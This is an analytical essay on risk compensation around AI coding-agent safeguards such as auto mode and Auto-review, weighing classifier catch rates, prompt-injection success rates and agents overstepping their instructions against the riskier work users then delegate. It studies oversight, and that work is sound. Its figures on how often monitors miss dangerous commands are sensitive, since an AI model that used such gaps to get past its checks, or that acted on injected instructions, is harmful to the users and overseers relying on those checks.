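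In tests by the engineers who built auto mode, the full check missed 17% of 52 dangerous commands from real sessions, a rate that varies with the kind of action. They called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who had been approving every action carefully.

Customers describe other baselines. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three finished code changes in the morning. He said that only auto mode made this possible. Bypass mode would also have allowed it, but Nuro considered skipping the checks too dangerous to permit. The overnight work was therefore new for Nuro, whereas a firm with looser rules might have done the same run without checks, in which case auto mode would have made it safer.

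### How much more work before the gain is gone

If a safeguard lets through a smaller share of the harm, total harm still rises once people expose themselves to enough more of it. The break-even multiple is the point where the two effects cancel:

break-even multiple = share of harm that gets through at the baseline ÷ share that gets through with the safeguard

Anthropic published two comparisons that let us work this out. For the first, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the command did no damage.

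Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode missed 116. Under auto mode, the agent would have to attempt about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through as under manual approval. Sampling variation would only move that figure between roughly 6.6 and 9.3, but a different baseline changes it much more.

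| Who checks the commands at the baseline | Dangerous commands that get through | Break-even multiple with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 9.1 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 8.6 |
| All testers | 86.4% | 7.8 |
| A reviewer who catches half | 50% | 4.5 |
| A reviewer who catches 95% | 5% | 0.45 |

The top three rows have similar values because people who click through prompts stop hardly more dangerous commands than having no reviewer would. The last row is below 1, so a firm with a very careful reviewer would let through a larger number of dangerous commands after switching to the safeguard, even if it gave the agent no new work.

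All of this assumes that the catch rates carry over to real work, that they stay the same as the work changes, and that the commands auto mode misses do as much damage on average as the ones people miss. The first assumption is doubtful because testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. The planted commands were also blatant. In the smaller set from real sessions, auto mode missed 17% of dangerous commands. At that rate, if people still caught 13.6%, the multiple would be about 5.

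The other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic selected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 was roughly comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

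Dividing the 6.3% rate of serious harm in flagged sessions under manual approval by the 2.4% rate under auto mode gives a break-even multiple of about 2.6. At these rates, 63 of 1,000 flagged sessions under manual approval would contain serious harm, and about 2,600 flagged sessions under auto mode would produce as many. Total harm breaks even at this point only if the auto mode rate stays at 2.4% as the number of sessions grows and serious harms do the same damage on average in both modes.

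The multiple compares only flagged sessions, and it could be very different across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm occurs in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. The bias could also run the other way. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If a command that the classifier has already blocked can trigger a flag, the auto mode group would include many sessions where nothing went wrong.

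Session length adds to the problem, as it does for any per-run rate. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so a session under auto mode may contain much more work.

### What 25% more code does not reveal

Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes that programmers submit to a shared project. That is 1.25 times as many, far below the break-even multiples of 2.6 and 7.8. If harm grew in proportion to pull requests, which it may not, serious harm would fall by about half on the session figures and by 84% on the tester figures.

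The example shows why harm might not grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Suppose that "without the safeguard" means manual approval. Adding 200 database tasks to 1,000 routine ones increases the number of tasks by 20%. Under manual approval, though, harmful events would rise from 10 to 22 and losses from $5,000 to $29,000. Exposure to harm would be 2.2 times as high in events and 5.8 times as high in dollars.

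The firm's losses could rise or fall if the example's safeguard were replaced with one as good as auto mode. If the new safeguard cuts harm by a factor of 2.6, the firm has about 8 harmful events a month instead of 10, but its losses more than double to about $11,000. If it cuts harm by a factor of 7.8, losses fall to about $3,700. Either result is compatible with a 20% or 25% rise in output.

The missing figure is how risky the additional work was. Nothing Anthropic has published about auto mode shows whether its users moved on to more dangerous tasks. Nor do pull requests cover everything an agent does, since an agent can reconfigure a live server without submitting any code. (Whether more pull requests mean more value is a separate matter.)

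### Who chose auto mode

Users who adopted auto mode before August chose it themselves, so they probably differ from users who didn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Adopters of auto mode are therefore probably more experienced, and experienced programmers may ship more code in any mode, which could explain some of the 25%.

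Users' choice of mode may distort the safety figures even more, because the same person can use different modes for different jobs. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this practice, but it puts the most dangerous work in the manual group.

Suppose both modes are equally safe, with serious harm in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the rest. If 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions touched production, the overall rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The published gap would then appear even if auto mode prevented no harm.

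Such a lopsided split seems unlikely, and some evidence suggests that people don't divide their work this way. In the user study *Delegating or Doing* (2026), participants could carry out operations themselves or ask an assistant through a chat window. The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for destructive operations, but deletions averaged slightly more chat interactions than updates (0.386 against 0.250). *Delegating or Doing* suggests that reliance on an assistant reflects a person's general habits more than the task. If so, the two groups of sessions differ mainly in who was using the agent, which still makes them hard to compare.

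The tester experiment avoids this problem because the humans and the classifier judged the same commands, so it is good evidence that auto mode catches more than people who click through prompts. The session figures point the same way, but the size of the gap is less reliable, partly because a model graded the harm. The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for an action, which is unclear when the user clicked "approve" without reading.

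### Work was already changing

Comparing the same users before and after they switched to auto mode would remove fixed differences between people, but not changes that would have happened anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, mostly before auto mode existed. Over those months, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

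People gave the agent more valuable work closer to live systems, which is roughly what risk compensation would look like, but auto mode cannot have caused most of the change. If a study compared the autumn of 2025 with the summer of 2026, its estimate of auto mode's effect would include a trend that better models and growing familiarity had probably started.

The length of unattended work has a similar history. Anthropic found that the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived. The company could not separate the effects of harder tasks, better models and a changing user base.

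### Other developers' checks

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review. Most actions run inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely this interrupts users with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, the reviewer denied 7, and 3 ended with a question to the user. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

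Auto-review's stated purpose also includes more delegation. It "expands what Codex can do without human intervention" while blocking many seriously harmful actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, which gives a break-even multiple of about 10 compared with no review. Trębacz and colleagues did not test how many of those cases people would catch, so no multiple is available for manual approval. They report that frustrated users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox and the approvals.

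A direct comparison with unchecked agents exists for one threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the tests, and reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The break-even multiple is therefore about 3.3. Anthropic also reports that attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never in auto mode. When so few attacks succeed without a safeguard, adding one can prevent very few, and even a small amount of riskier delegation could outweigh the gain.

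The code editor Cursor has published figures on interruptions but not on harm. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They want agents to have "real autonomy" and to slow down when the stakes are high. Interruption figures measure the feature's convenience, and they would look just as good if the classifier missed most of the dangerous actions.

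### A rollout that would answer the question

Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods, mainly to measure output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in one week of January 2026. It used engineers who had not adopted the agents to forecast how much code the adopters would otherwise have merged. This comparison accounts for company-wide trends, but not for whatever led some engineers to adopt the agents at that time.

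A change that users did not choose allows a better comparison with what they would otherwise have done. A US export-control directive cut off all customers from the model Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the interruption as a natural experiment. The paper applies difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among people who had never used the model from the change among people who lost it. For ordinary upgrades, which developers chose themselves, it reports only an association.

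When a change reaches people at different times, those who don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies this staggered design to open-source projects that adopted coding agents, matching each with similar projects. The same study can also measure both output and mistakes. LeadDev describes University of Chicago research on Cursor's agent that found 39% more merged pull requests and no worse rate of reverts, which are changes that programmers later undid. Reverts are a useful measure of bad code, but a count of reverts would not include damage such as a deleted database.

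The developer of a safeguard like auto mode could put companies in random order and switch the default for a few hundred of them each month. Randomizing individual tasks would be a mistake, because the study is meant to measure which tasks users choose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, had this problem when it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that software developers submitted. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR notes that randomizing by participant eases this problem but makes recruitment harder, though a safeguard's developer that is already changing a default would not need to recruit anyone.

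The analysis should compare all companies that got the new default early with all those still waiting, whatever mode their staff use. Comparing companies by the mode their staff chose would reintroduce self-selection. Suppose the new default raises auto mode's share of sessions from 30% to 80%, and average losses fall by $1,000 a month per company. Only half of the sessions switched, so switching all of them would save about $2,000 a month, if those that switched are typical and the default affects losses only through the choice of mode.

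To separate the check's effect from the change in behavior, the developer could run the classifier silently at the companies still waiting, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The developer could then forecast losses with the check on and behavior held fixed, which an offset fraction requires. If companies like the example firm were losing $5,000 a month, the forecast would be $2,500. Companies with the new default would lose $14,500, and the $12,000 above the forecast would be the harm from added delegation. The forecast would be somewhat rough because the silent check cannot show what the agent would have tried after a block.

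Both groups would also have to report losses from work that people do by hand. If employees at the waiting companies were losing $8,000 a month on the database tasks, the harm from added delegation would fall from $12,000 to $4,000, and the offset fraction from 480% to 160%.

The experiment would need to run for many months, since people hand over control gradually, and some companies would have to keep the old default throughout, which is getting harder. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" setting in May 2026, a week before Auto-review became the recommended default, though users can still get the same behavior by leaving the list of permitted actions empty.

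Anthropic may already have the data for a rough version of this comparison. It made auto mode the default on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for large enterprise customers at first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Enterprise customers could serve as the comparison group for the period in between, if their work and that of other users had been changing at a similar pace before August. Anthropic has also developed a way to score individual agent actions for risk, and says it can monitor whether use is moving toward riskier tasks. Scoring both groups' actions, including the commands that the classifier blocked, would show whether the new default led people to delegate more dangerous work.

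## Counting the value of the newly delegated tasks

Even a perfect rollout experiment would measure only the losses from the newly delegated tasks. The 200 database tasks add $12,000 a month in losses but are also worth $20,000 a month. Scoring the safeguard therefore means comparing the firm's net benefit in three cases.

| | Value of tasks | Losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
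| With the safeguard, same tasks | $20,000 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| With the safeguard and the database tasks | $40,000 | $14,500 | $25,500 |

If the firm had kept to routine work, the safeguard would have been worth $2,500 a month. Because the firm also delegated the database work, the safeguard is worth $10,500 a month, even though losses nearly tripled.

These figures assume that nobody did the database tasks before. If employees did them by hand, causing an average of $40 in damage per task, the firm was already getting the $100 of value from each task. Delegating then saves the employees' time but adds $20 in damage per task. If labor costs $50 per task, the database work adds $6,000 a month to net benefit instead of $8,000. If labor costs less than $20 per task, the firm should keep doing the work by hand.

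### Why a well-informed user cannot lose

The same result holds for any user who knows the odds, bears all the losses and freely chooses what to delegate. Such a user delegates a task only when its value exceeds its expected loss. Now add a free safeguard that lowers the expected loss on some tasks and raises it on none. If the user keeps delegating the same tasks, net benefit rises by the amount of harm prevented. The user could stay with those tasks, and so will switch to a different selection only if it is better still. Therefore:

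net benefit with new tasks ≥ net benefit with the same tasks ≥ net benefit without the safeguard

For the firm, the inequality is $25,500 ≥ $17,500 ≥ $15,000. A well-informed user gains at least as much from a safeguard after changing behavior as before, no matter how much total harm rises. The firm's offset fraction is 480%, yet its gain is more than four times what the security team's forecast implied.

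The gain also has an upper limit. Without the safeguard, delegating all 1,200 tasks would have left the firm with $11,000 a month instead of $15,000, so it delegated fewer. The safeguard prevents $14,500 of losses on the 1,200 tasks, which raises the $11,000 to $25,500. Because the firm started from $15,000, it gained $10,500, less than the $14,500 of losses prevented. In general, the gain lies between the harm prevented on the old tasks ($2,500 here) and the harm prevented on the new selection ($14,500). Calculating either limit doesn't require knowing what a task is worth.

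A real safeguard's costs include its price and the losses from any legitimate commands it blocks. If those came to $3,000 a month, the safeguard would not be worth buying for a firm with only routine work, but it would be for the example firm, entirely because of the added delegation.

### Tasks barely worth delegating

Even when a user cannot end up worse off, the gain may be very small. Suppose each database task were worth $61 instead of $100. The firm would still delegate all 200, since the expected loss on each is $60. These tasks would add the same $12,000 in expected losses as before but only $200 in net benefit.

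When safety improves slightly, most of the newly delegated tasks are like these. Suppose the values of the 200 database tasks are spread evenly from $60 to $120. We can then compare safeguards of different strengths.

| Cut in the chance of a loss | Database tasks newly delegated | Losses they add | Net benefit they add | Savings on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,500 |
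| 5% | 20 | $2,280 | $60 | $250 |
| 0.5% | 2 | $239 | $0.60 | $25 |

With the 5% cut, the expected loss on a database task falls from $120 to $114. The firm newly delegates only tasks worth between those two amounts and gains an average of $3 on each. With a safeguard a tenth as strong, it would newly delegate a tenth as many tasks and gain a tenth as much on each, so the added net benefit would be a hundredth as large, while the expected loss per task would hardly change. This is an application of the envelope theorem.

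For a small improvement, the change in behavior is nearly neutral for the user. In the 5% case, an evaluator who ignored it would put the firm's gain at $250 instead of $310, but would expect losses to fall by $250 when they actually rise by $2,030. The small gain on each task is the weak point in the case for calling riskier delegation a benefit, because a slight misjudgment of the odds or a small cost to somebody else is enough to make the added work a net loss.

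A task that was barely worth delegating after one release becomes more profitable with each later release. If the firm reached the 50% cut in a hundred small steps, it would still gain the full $6,000, but an evaluator who scored each release separately would record almost all of it as savings on tasks the firm had already delegated.

### Noland's diagram

Noland illustrates this choice for road safety with a graph that has safety on the vertical axis and mobility, meaning how much and how fast people travel, on the horizontal axis. A downward-sloping curve shows the combinations that drivers can reach with existing cars and roads. Better technology moves the curve outward, and drivers who started at point A on the old curve can end up at any of three points on the new one.

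- At B, they take the whole improvement as safety. Engineers assume this when they hold behavior fixed.
- At C, they are somewhat safer and also travel more. Noland considers this the most likely outcome.
- At D, they travel so much more that they end up less safe than at A.

The firm would be at B if it kept to its 1,000 routine tasks and at C if it added 20 database tasks. It added all 200, so it is at D. Where drivers end up depends on how much they value mobility relative to safety, so D can be best for a driver who values the extra travel highly.

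Noland concludes that cost-benefit studies should count the gains in mobility as well as the forecast improvement in safety. He also doubts that people typically respond to safety improvements by driving recklessly, which is what Peltzman's phrase "driving intensity" suggests. They may instead travel more, or let a teenager take the car alone because it is safer. He notes that if airliners still crashed at 1950s rates, there would be about one major crash a week worldwide, and fewer people would fly. It would be odd to count all the extra flights since then as a failure of aviation safety.

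Counting mobility as a benefit requires putting a value on it, and that value can be badly wrong. Noland cites the engineer Ezra Hauer, who showed that existing estimates sometimes value an hour of life below an hour of delay. Hauer found it absurd that "travel time and time being dead should have the same value". Similarly, a firm that overvalues its database tasks can justify almost any amount of damage.

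### HIV medication and condoms

Doctors had a similar dispute over pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a pill that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It is more than 90% effective when taken as prescribed, but some doctors worried that patients would stop using condoms. In *Prevention paradox*, Calabrese, Earnshaw and colleagues (2018) found that medical students were less inclined to prescribe the pill to the patients who needed it most. PrEP protects people who don't use condoms, so withholding it from them leaves them with no protection.

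According to Infection Control Today, Marcus and colleagues (2019) argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that expected changes in behavior do not justify withholding PrEP. They also counted benefits besides preventing infections, which ContagionLive lists as less anxiety, more intimacy and pleasure, and the chance for couples in which one partner has HIV to conceive without passing it on. In interviews for *Sex without fear*, many gay men in England said they enjoyed sex more because they worried less, and a few had entered their first relationship since starting PrEP.

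The doctors' prediction about condoms was often right. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic between 2017 and 2019. They used condoms less, though their number of partners and their drug use stayed the same. They also had very high rates of other sexually transmitted infections, particularly rectal gonorrhea and chlamydia. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, also found PrEP use associated with more sex without condoms, although the data are sparse.

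*Pre-exposure HIV prophylaxis may lead to riskier behavior and increased STIs* (Nam and Fisher, 2019) summarizes a study in which sexually transmitted infections other than HIV rose after gay and bisexual men started PrEP. A subgroup of patients accounted for most of these infections. It is less clear whether changed behavior explains such increases, a question that *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) examines with Danish data. People may start PrEP when their sex lives are already changing. Clinics also test PrEP users often, which detects infections that would otherwise go unnoticed.

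The dispute is easier to settle if the infections are counted separately. If PrEP prevents at least 90% of HIV infections, a person who never used condoms would need at least ten times as much exposure to return to their old risk. The multiple is lower for someone who gives up condoms when they start taking it. PrEP was never expected to prevent gonorrhea or chlamydia, so calculating an offset fraction for them would require dividing by zero, and every case due to changed behavior is added harm. But doctors can usually cure those infections, and Marcus and colleagues point out that regular care catches them early. The case for prescribing PrEP is therefore strong even for a doctor who gives no weight to pleasure or intimacy. Giving them weight makes the case stronger for the patient, but not necessarily for partners, who can also catch the infections.

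### Energy that efficiency was supposed to save

Energy economists calculate the same offset fraction for energy instead of harm, and call the offset the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but its owner responds by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, so the rebound is 10% of the expected saving.

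Some policymakers have treated that kilowatt-hour as a loss and designed policies to "mitigate" the rebound. Gillingham and colleagues think this is a mistake, and probably a harmful one, because it aims to minimize energy use rather than improve people's welfare. The owner could have run the new machine as much as the old one but chose more cooling, so by the same reasoning that applied to the firm, the owner must be better off. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that the rebound is a benefit of an efficiency policy unless it severely harms others, for example through pollution.

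However, the benefit may be tiny. If electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner saves $2 a year on cooling that he would have bought anyway. He gains only about one cent from the extra cooling, because it wasn't worth buying at the old price and the new price is only a tenth lower. If pollution from the extra use costs more than that cent, the extra use is a net loss, so the pollution doesn't have to be "severe" when the improvement is small. The new air conditioner would still be worth having, since it saves 9 kilowatt-hours overall.

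Most reliable estimates of the direct rebound for driving and household electricity fall between 5% and 25%. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that the total rebound usually exceeds 60%, and they find little support for "backfire", in which efficiency raises energy use. The firm's 480% is far above these figures. People's demand for cooling is limited, whereas the firm had been holding back a whole class of work. The firm's net benefit still rose, and the argument for why it rose does not depend on the size of the offset.

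They also point out that an efficiency policy often changes more than efficiency. In one field experiment, households received washing machines that used less energy but were also larger and gentler on clothes, and they washed more clothes per load. Lower running costs cannot be the only explanation for the increase. Auto mode similarly changes the risk and removes most of the interruptions, so some of a programmer's extra delegation may be a response to the time saved rather than risk compensation. The extra delegation counts toward net benefit whatever the reason for it, as long as the evaluator also counts the time saved.

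### What the tasks are worth

The $100 value of a database task is an assumption. Real firms rarely know what such a task is worth, so they use substitutes, and the easiest to collect is the amount of code shipped. The 25% increase in pull requests among auto mode users would mean 25% more value only if the additional changes were as useful as the rest. They could be worth less if programmers had already done the most useful work, or more if they resembled the firm's database tasks.

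Counting code also misses much of what people delegate. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens (the units in which AI use is metered), they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Up to two fifths of token use did not vary with commits. That use was probably a mix of waste and useful work that never becomes code. In a survey at the company, technical staff reported using coding agents for analysis, research, planning or other non-coding work in 89% of their evaluations.

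The survey also asked about work people did only because the agent existed. Of 44 substantive answers, 36% described work in an unfamiliar area and 25% described tasks that people would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. One respondent wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try", which comes close to describing risk compensation. But when asked what kind of value their week's tasks created, 59% chose experiments and learning without tangible value so far. Such work may prove valuable later, but a firm that valued it at $100 a task today would be guessing.

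Even useful code may add little value if something else the work needs is scarce. METR (2026) asks how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. That depends on whether code can replace the rest of the job, such as thinking and running experiments, or only complements it. Suppose code counts for 30% of the job. If it were a perfect substitute for the rest, eight times the code would create 3.1 times the value. If the researcher needed both in fixed proportions, the extra code would add nothing. A common middle assumption (a Cobb–Douglas production function) gives about 1.9 times the value.

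An example in a survey by METR (2026) illustrates a different flaw in counting hours saved. A researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Suppose it takes half an hour instead of five hours. The researcher appears to have saved four and a half hours, but would never have spent five hours on it. The dashboard was worth less than five hours of the researcher's time and presumably at least half an hour, so the gain is between zero and four and a half hours.

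The 349 technical workers in that survey reported a median speedup of 3 times but an increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them faster to do. METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its staff on tasks done with Claude Code, and treated these as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Epoch AI estimated how long the merged code of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can save more than 24 hours in a day, so people must have done some work that they would not have done without AI.

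Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for measuring value. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% of engineers were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour.

Controlled studies can measure AI's effect, but usually only on tasks that people would have done anyway or that researchers picked. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In the experiment that began in August 2025, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks these later figures probably underestimate the speedup. It adds that differences in time may not reflect differences in value, because developers attempted different kinds of tasks with agents.

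*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) comes closer to measuring new work. Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with agents and 25% with copilots, which leave more of the work to the person. They also spent half as much time with agents. Nobody solved either of the data analysis problems without an agent. This is good evidence that agents make some tasks possible, but the researchers chose the tasks, so it does not show that anyone would have found them worth doing.

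The argument about well-informed users holds only if people know which tasks an agent will do well, and some evidence suggests they do. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But the developers were predicting time savings, and someone who can predict those may not know how often an agent deletes something by mistake.

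Willingness to pay is the most promising measure in principle, because it covers every kind of work and subtracts the drawbacks that the person notices. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and employees are the wrong people to ask when most of the value goes to their employers. METR suggests asking employers, and actually removing some respondents' access so that the question isn't hypothetical.

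The same method would work for a safeguard. A researcher could ask firms the least they would accept to switch it off for a month, then pay some of them to do it. The example firm would want at least $10,500. If it could use the agent only for routine tasks, it would want $2,500. The $8,000 difference is the value of the added delegation minus the losses the firm expects to bear.

The firm's past choices give a rougher estimate of a task's value for free. The firm refused to delegate a database task when the expected loss was $120 and agreed when it was $60. If the firm knew the odds, delegating the task must be worth between $60 and $120 to it.

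### Intended and beneficial

Anthropic and OpenAI both intend their automatic checks to lead to more delegation, but that doesn't make the added work worth doing. A vendor that charges by use earns more when its customers delegate more, even if the customers lose money on the added tasks.

Intentions are also a poor guide to the value of a result, because planning a result doesn't make it better or worse. Engineers widened traffic lanes to give drivers more room for error, but some drivers used the room to go faster, and Noland found in American data that wider lanes generally increased deaths. PrEP was meant to prevent HIV, and the intimacy that users describe was an unplanned benefit.

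People's choices can also be poor evidence of a task's value when they are pushed to delegate. Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI, and that employees at Meta competed on a dashboard to be the company's top token user. If an employee delegates a task to reach a target, that choice doesn't show what the task is worth. Suppose the firm's database tasks were worth only $50 each, but a manager required staff to delegate them because the new safeguard was intended to expand the agent's work. The firm would lose an average of $10 on each task, and its net benefit would be $15,500 a month, compared with $17,500 if it had delegated only routine work.

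## Checking whether users understood the protection

Even without pressure from a manager, staff can delegate tasks at a loss if they believe a safeguard protects them better than it does. A well-informed user cannot lose from a free safeguard, but users who overestimate it compare each task's value with an expected loss that is too low, so they accept some tasks whose actual expected loss exceeds their value.

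Suppose the safeguard halves the risk on routine tasks, as before, and the firm believes the safeguard also cuts the chance of a loss on a database task from 6% to 3%. The firm delegates all 200 database tasks. The table shows the average monthly result for different values of the true chance of a loss on a database task.

| True chance of a loss on a database task | Expected loss per task | Net benefit of the 200 tasks | Firm's total net benefit | Compared with no safeguard |
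|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (as the firm believes) | $60 | $8,000 | $25,500 | up $10,500 |
| 4% | $80 | $4,000 | $21,500 | up $6,500 |
| 5% | $100 | $0 | $17,500 | up $2,500 |
| 5.625% | $112.50 | −$2,500 | $15,000 | no change |
| 6% (no protection) | $120 | −$4,000 | $13,500 | down $1,500 |

The new tasks break even when the chance of a loss is 5%, which is the value of a task divided by the size of a loss ($100 ÷ $2,000). Between 5% and about 5.6%, they lose money, but the $2,500 a month that the firm saves on routine tasks makes up for it. Above about 5.6%, the firm would be better off with no safeguard. If the safeguard does nothing for database tasks, the firm loses $1,500 a month relative to having none. Installing the safeguard was still a good idea, but delegating the database work was a mistake, since the firm would have gained $2,500 a month by using the safeguard on routine tasks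 alone.

The firm has a fair amount of room for error. It expected the safeguard to halve the risk, but the new tasks are profitable as long as the safeguard cuts the risk by more than a sixth. If each task were worth $61 instead of $100, the firm would have almost no room for error, because the tasks would lose money if the true risk were above 3.05%.

The firm can also learn from its mistakes. If the true chance is 6%, it will have about 12 losses a month on database tasks instead of the 6 it expected, and two months of records would usually be enough to notice. A firm with only five such tasks a month would need more than six years to collect the same evidence. Viscusi (2006) similarly argues in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that wrong beliefs about risk often matter little, because the stakes are small and people can make better decisions next time, but that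 errors about rare catastrophes may matter a great deal.

### Misperception can also shrink the response

The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that misperception can enlarge, shrink or have no effect on the response to a safeguard, although people often explain risk compensation as a false sense of security.

Any of these could happen to the example firm. If the true chance of a loss on a database task is 5.5%, a well-informed firm adds none of the tasks and a firm that believes the chance is 3% adds 200, so the whole response is due to the mistake. If the true chance is 3% and the firm believes it is 1%, it adds the same 200 tasks as a well-informed firm, because it has only 200 to add.

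If a firm is overconfident, a safeguard may not lead it to delegate any more tasks. Suppose the firm had always thought the agent half as risky as it was. Before the safeguard, it would have estimated the chance of a loss on a database task at 3% when it was really 6%, so it would already have been delegating all 200 of these tasks and losing $4,000 a month on them. The safeguard then cuts the true chance to 3%. The firm adds no tasks, and its net benefit rises from $11,000 to $25,500 a month. Even though the firm misjudged its agent, the safeguard is worth $14,500 a month to it, compared with $10,500 to a well-informed firm.

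Users may also underestimate a safeguard. A firm that thinks the chance is still 6% when it has fallen to 3% keeps the database tasks from the agent and forgoes $8,000 a month. Its losses fall from $5,000 to $2,500, exactly as the security team forecast, so anyone who judged the safeguard by total harm would consider this a perfect result. In this example, underestimating the safeguard costs the firm twice as much as trusting one that doesn't work, which would leave it $4,000 a month worse off than delegating only routine tasks.

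Publicity can lead people who underestimated a risk to overestimate it. Viscusi gives the example of Perrier, a bottled water found to contain traces of benzene. People may have underestimated the risk before the discovery, though it was never great. Afterwards they probably overestimated it, and the brand never regained its market share even though the benzene was gone. A widely reported accident with an AI agent could similarly put firms off tasks that a safeguard has since made worth delegating.

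### The lulling effect

The best-known claim that a safeguard misled its users concerns medicine bottles. In 1972, the US Food and Drug Administration required aspirin and some other drugs to have caps that young children find hard to open. In a 1984 paper, *The Lulling Effect*, Viscusi found no change in the trend of aspirin poisonings. But poisonings from painkillers such as acetaminophen rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Rising sales explained part of the increase, but 47% of it came from an upward shift, starting in 1972, that he could not otherwise explain. He estimated that the rule had led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year. He found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products.

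Viscusi's explanation was that parents thought the caps made bottles childproof and became careless with medicines in general, including those without the caps. In this account, the parents misunderstand the protection, unlike Peltzman's drivers, who know what a seat belt does and take more risk because a crash would hurt them less.

The blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprints the paper's conclusion but reports the 3,500 poisonings as 3,500 deaths. That number of deaths cannot be right, because *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972–2018*, a data series from the US consumer safety regulator (CPSC), shows 73 poisoning deaths among children under five in 1980, down from 216 in 1972.

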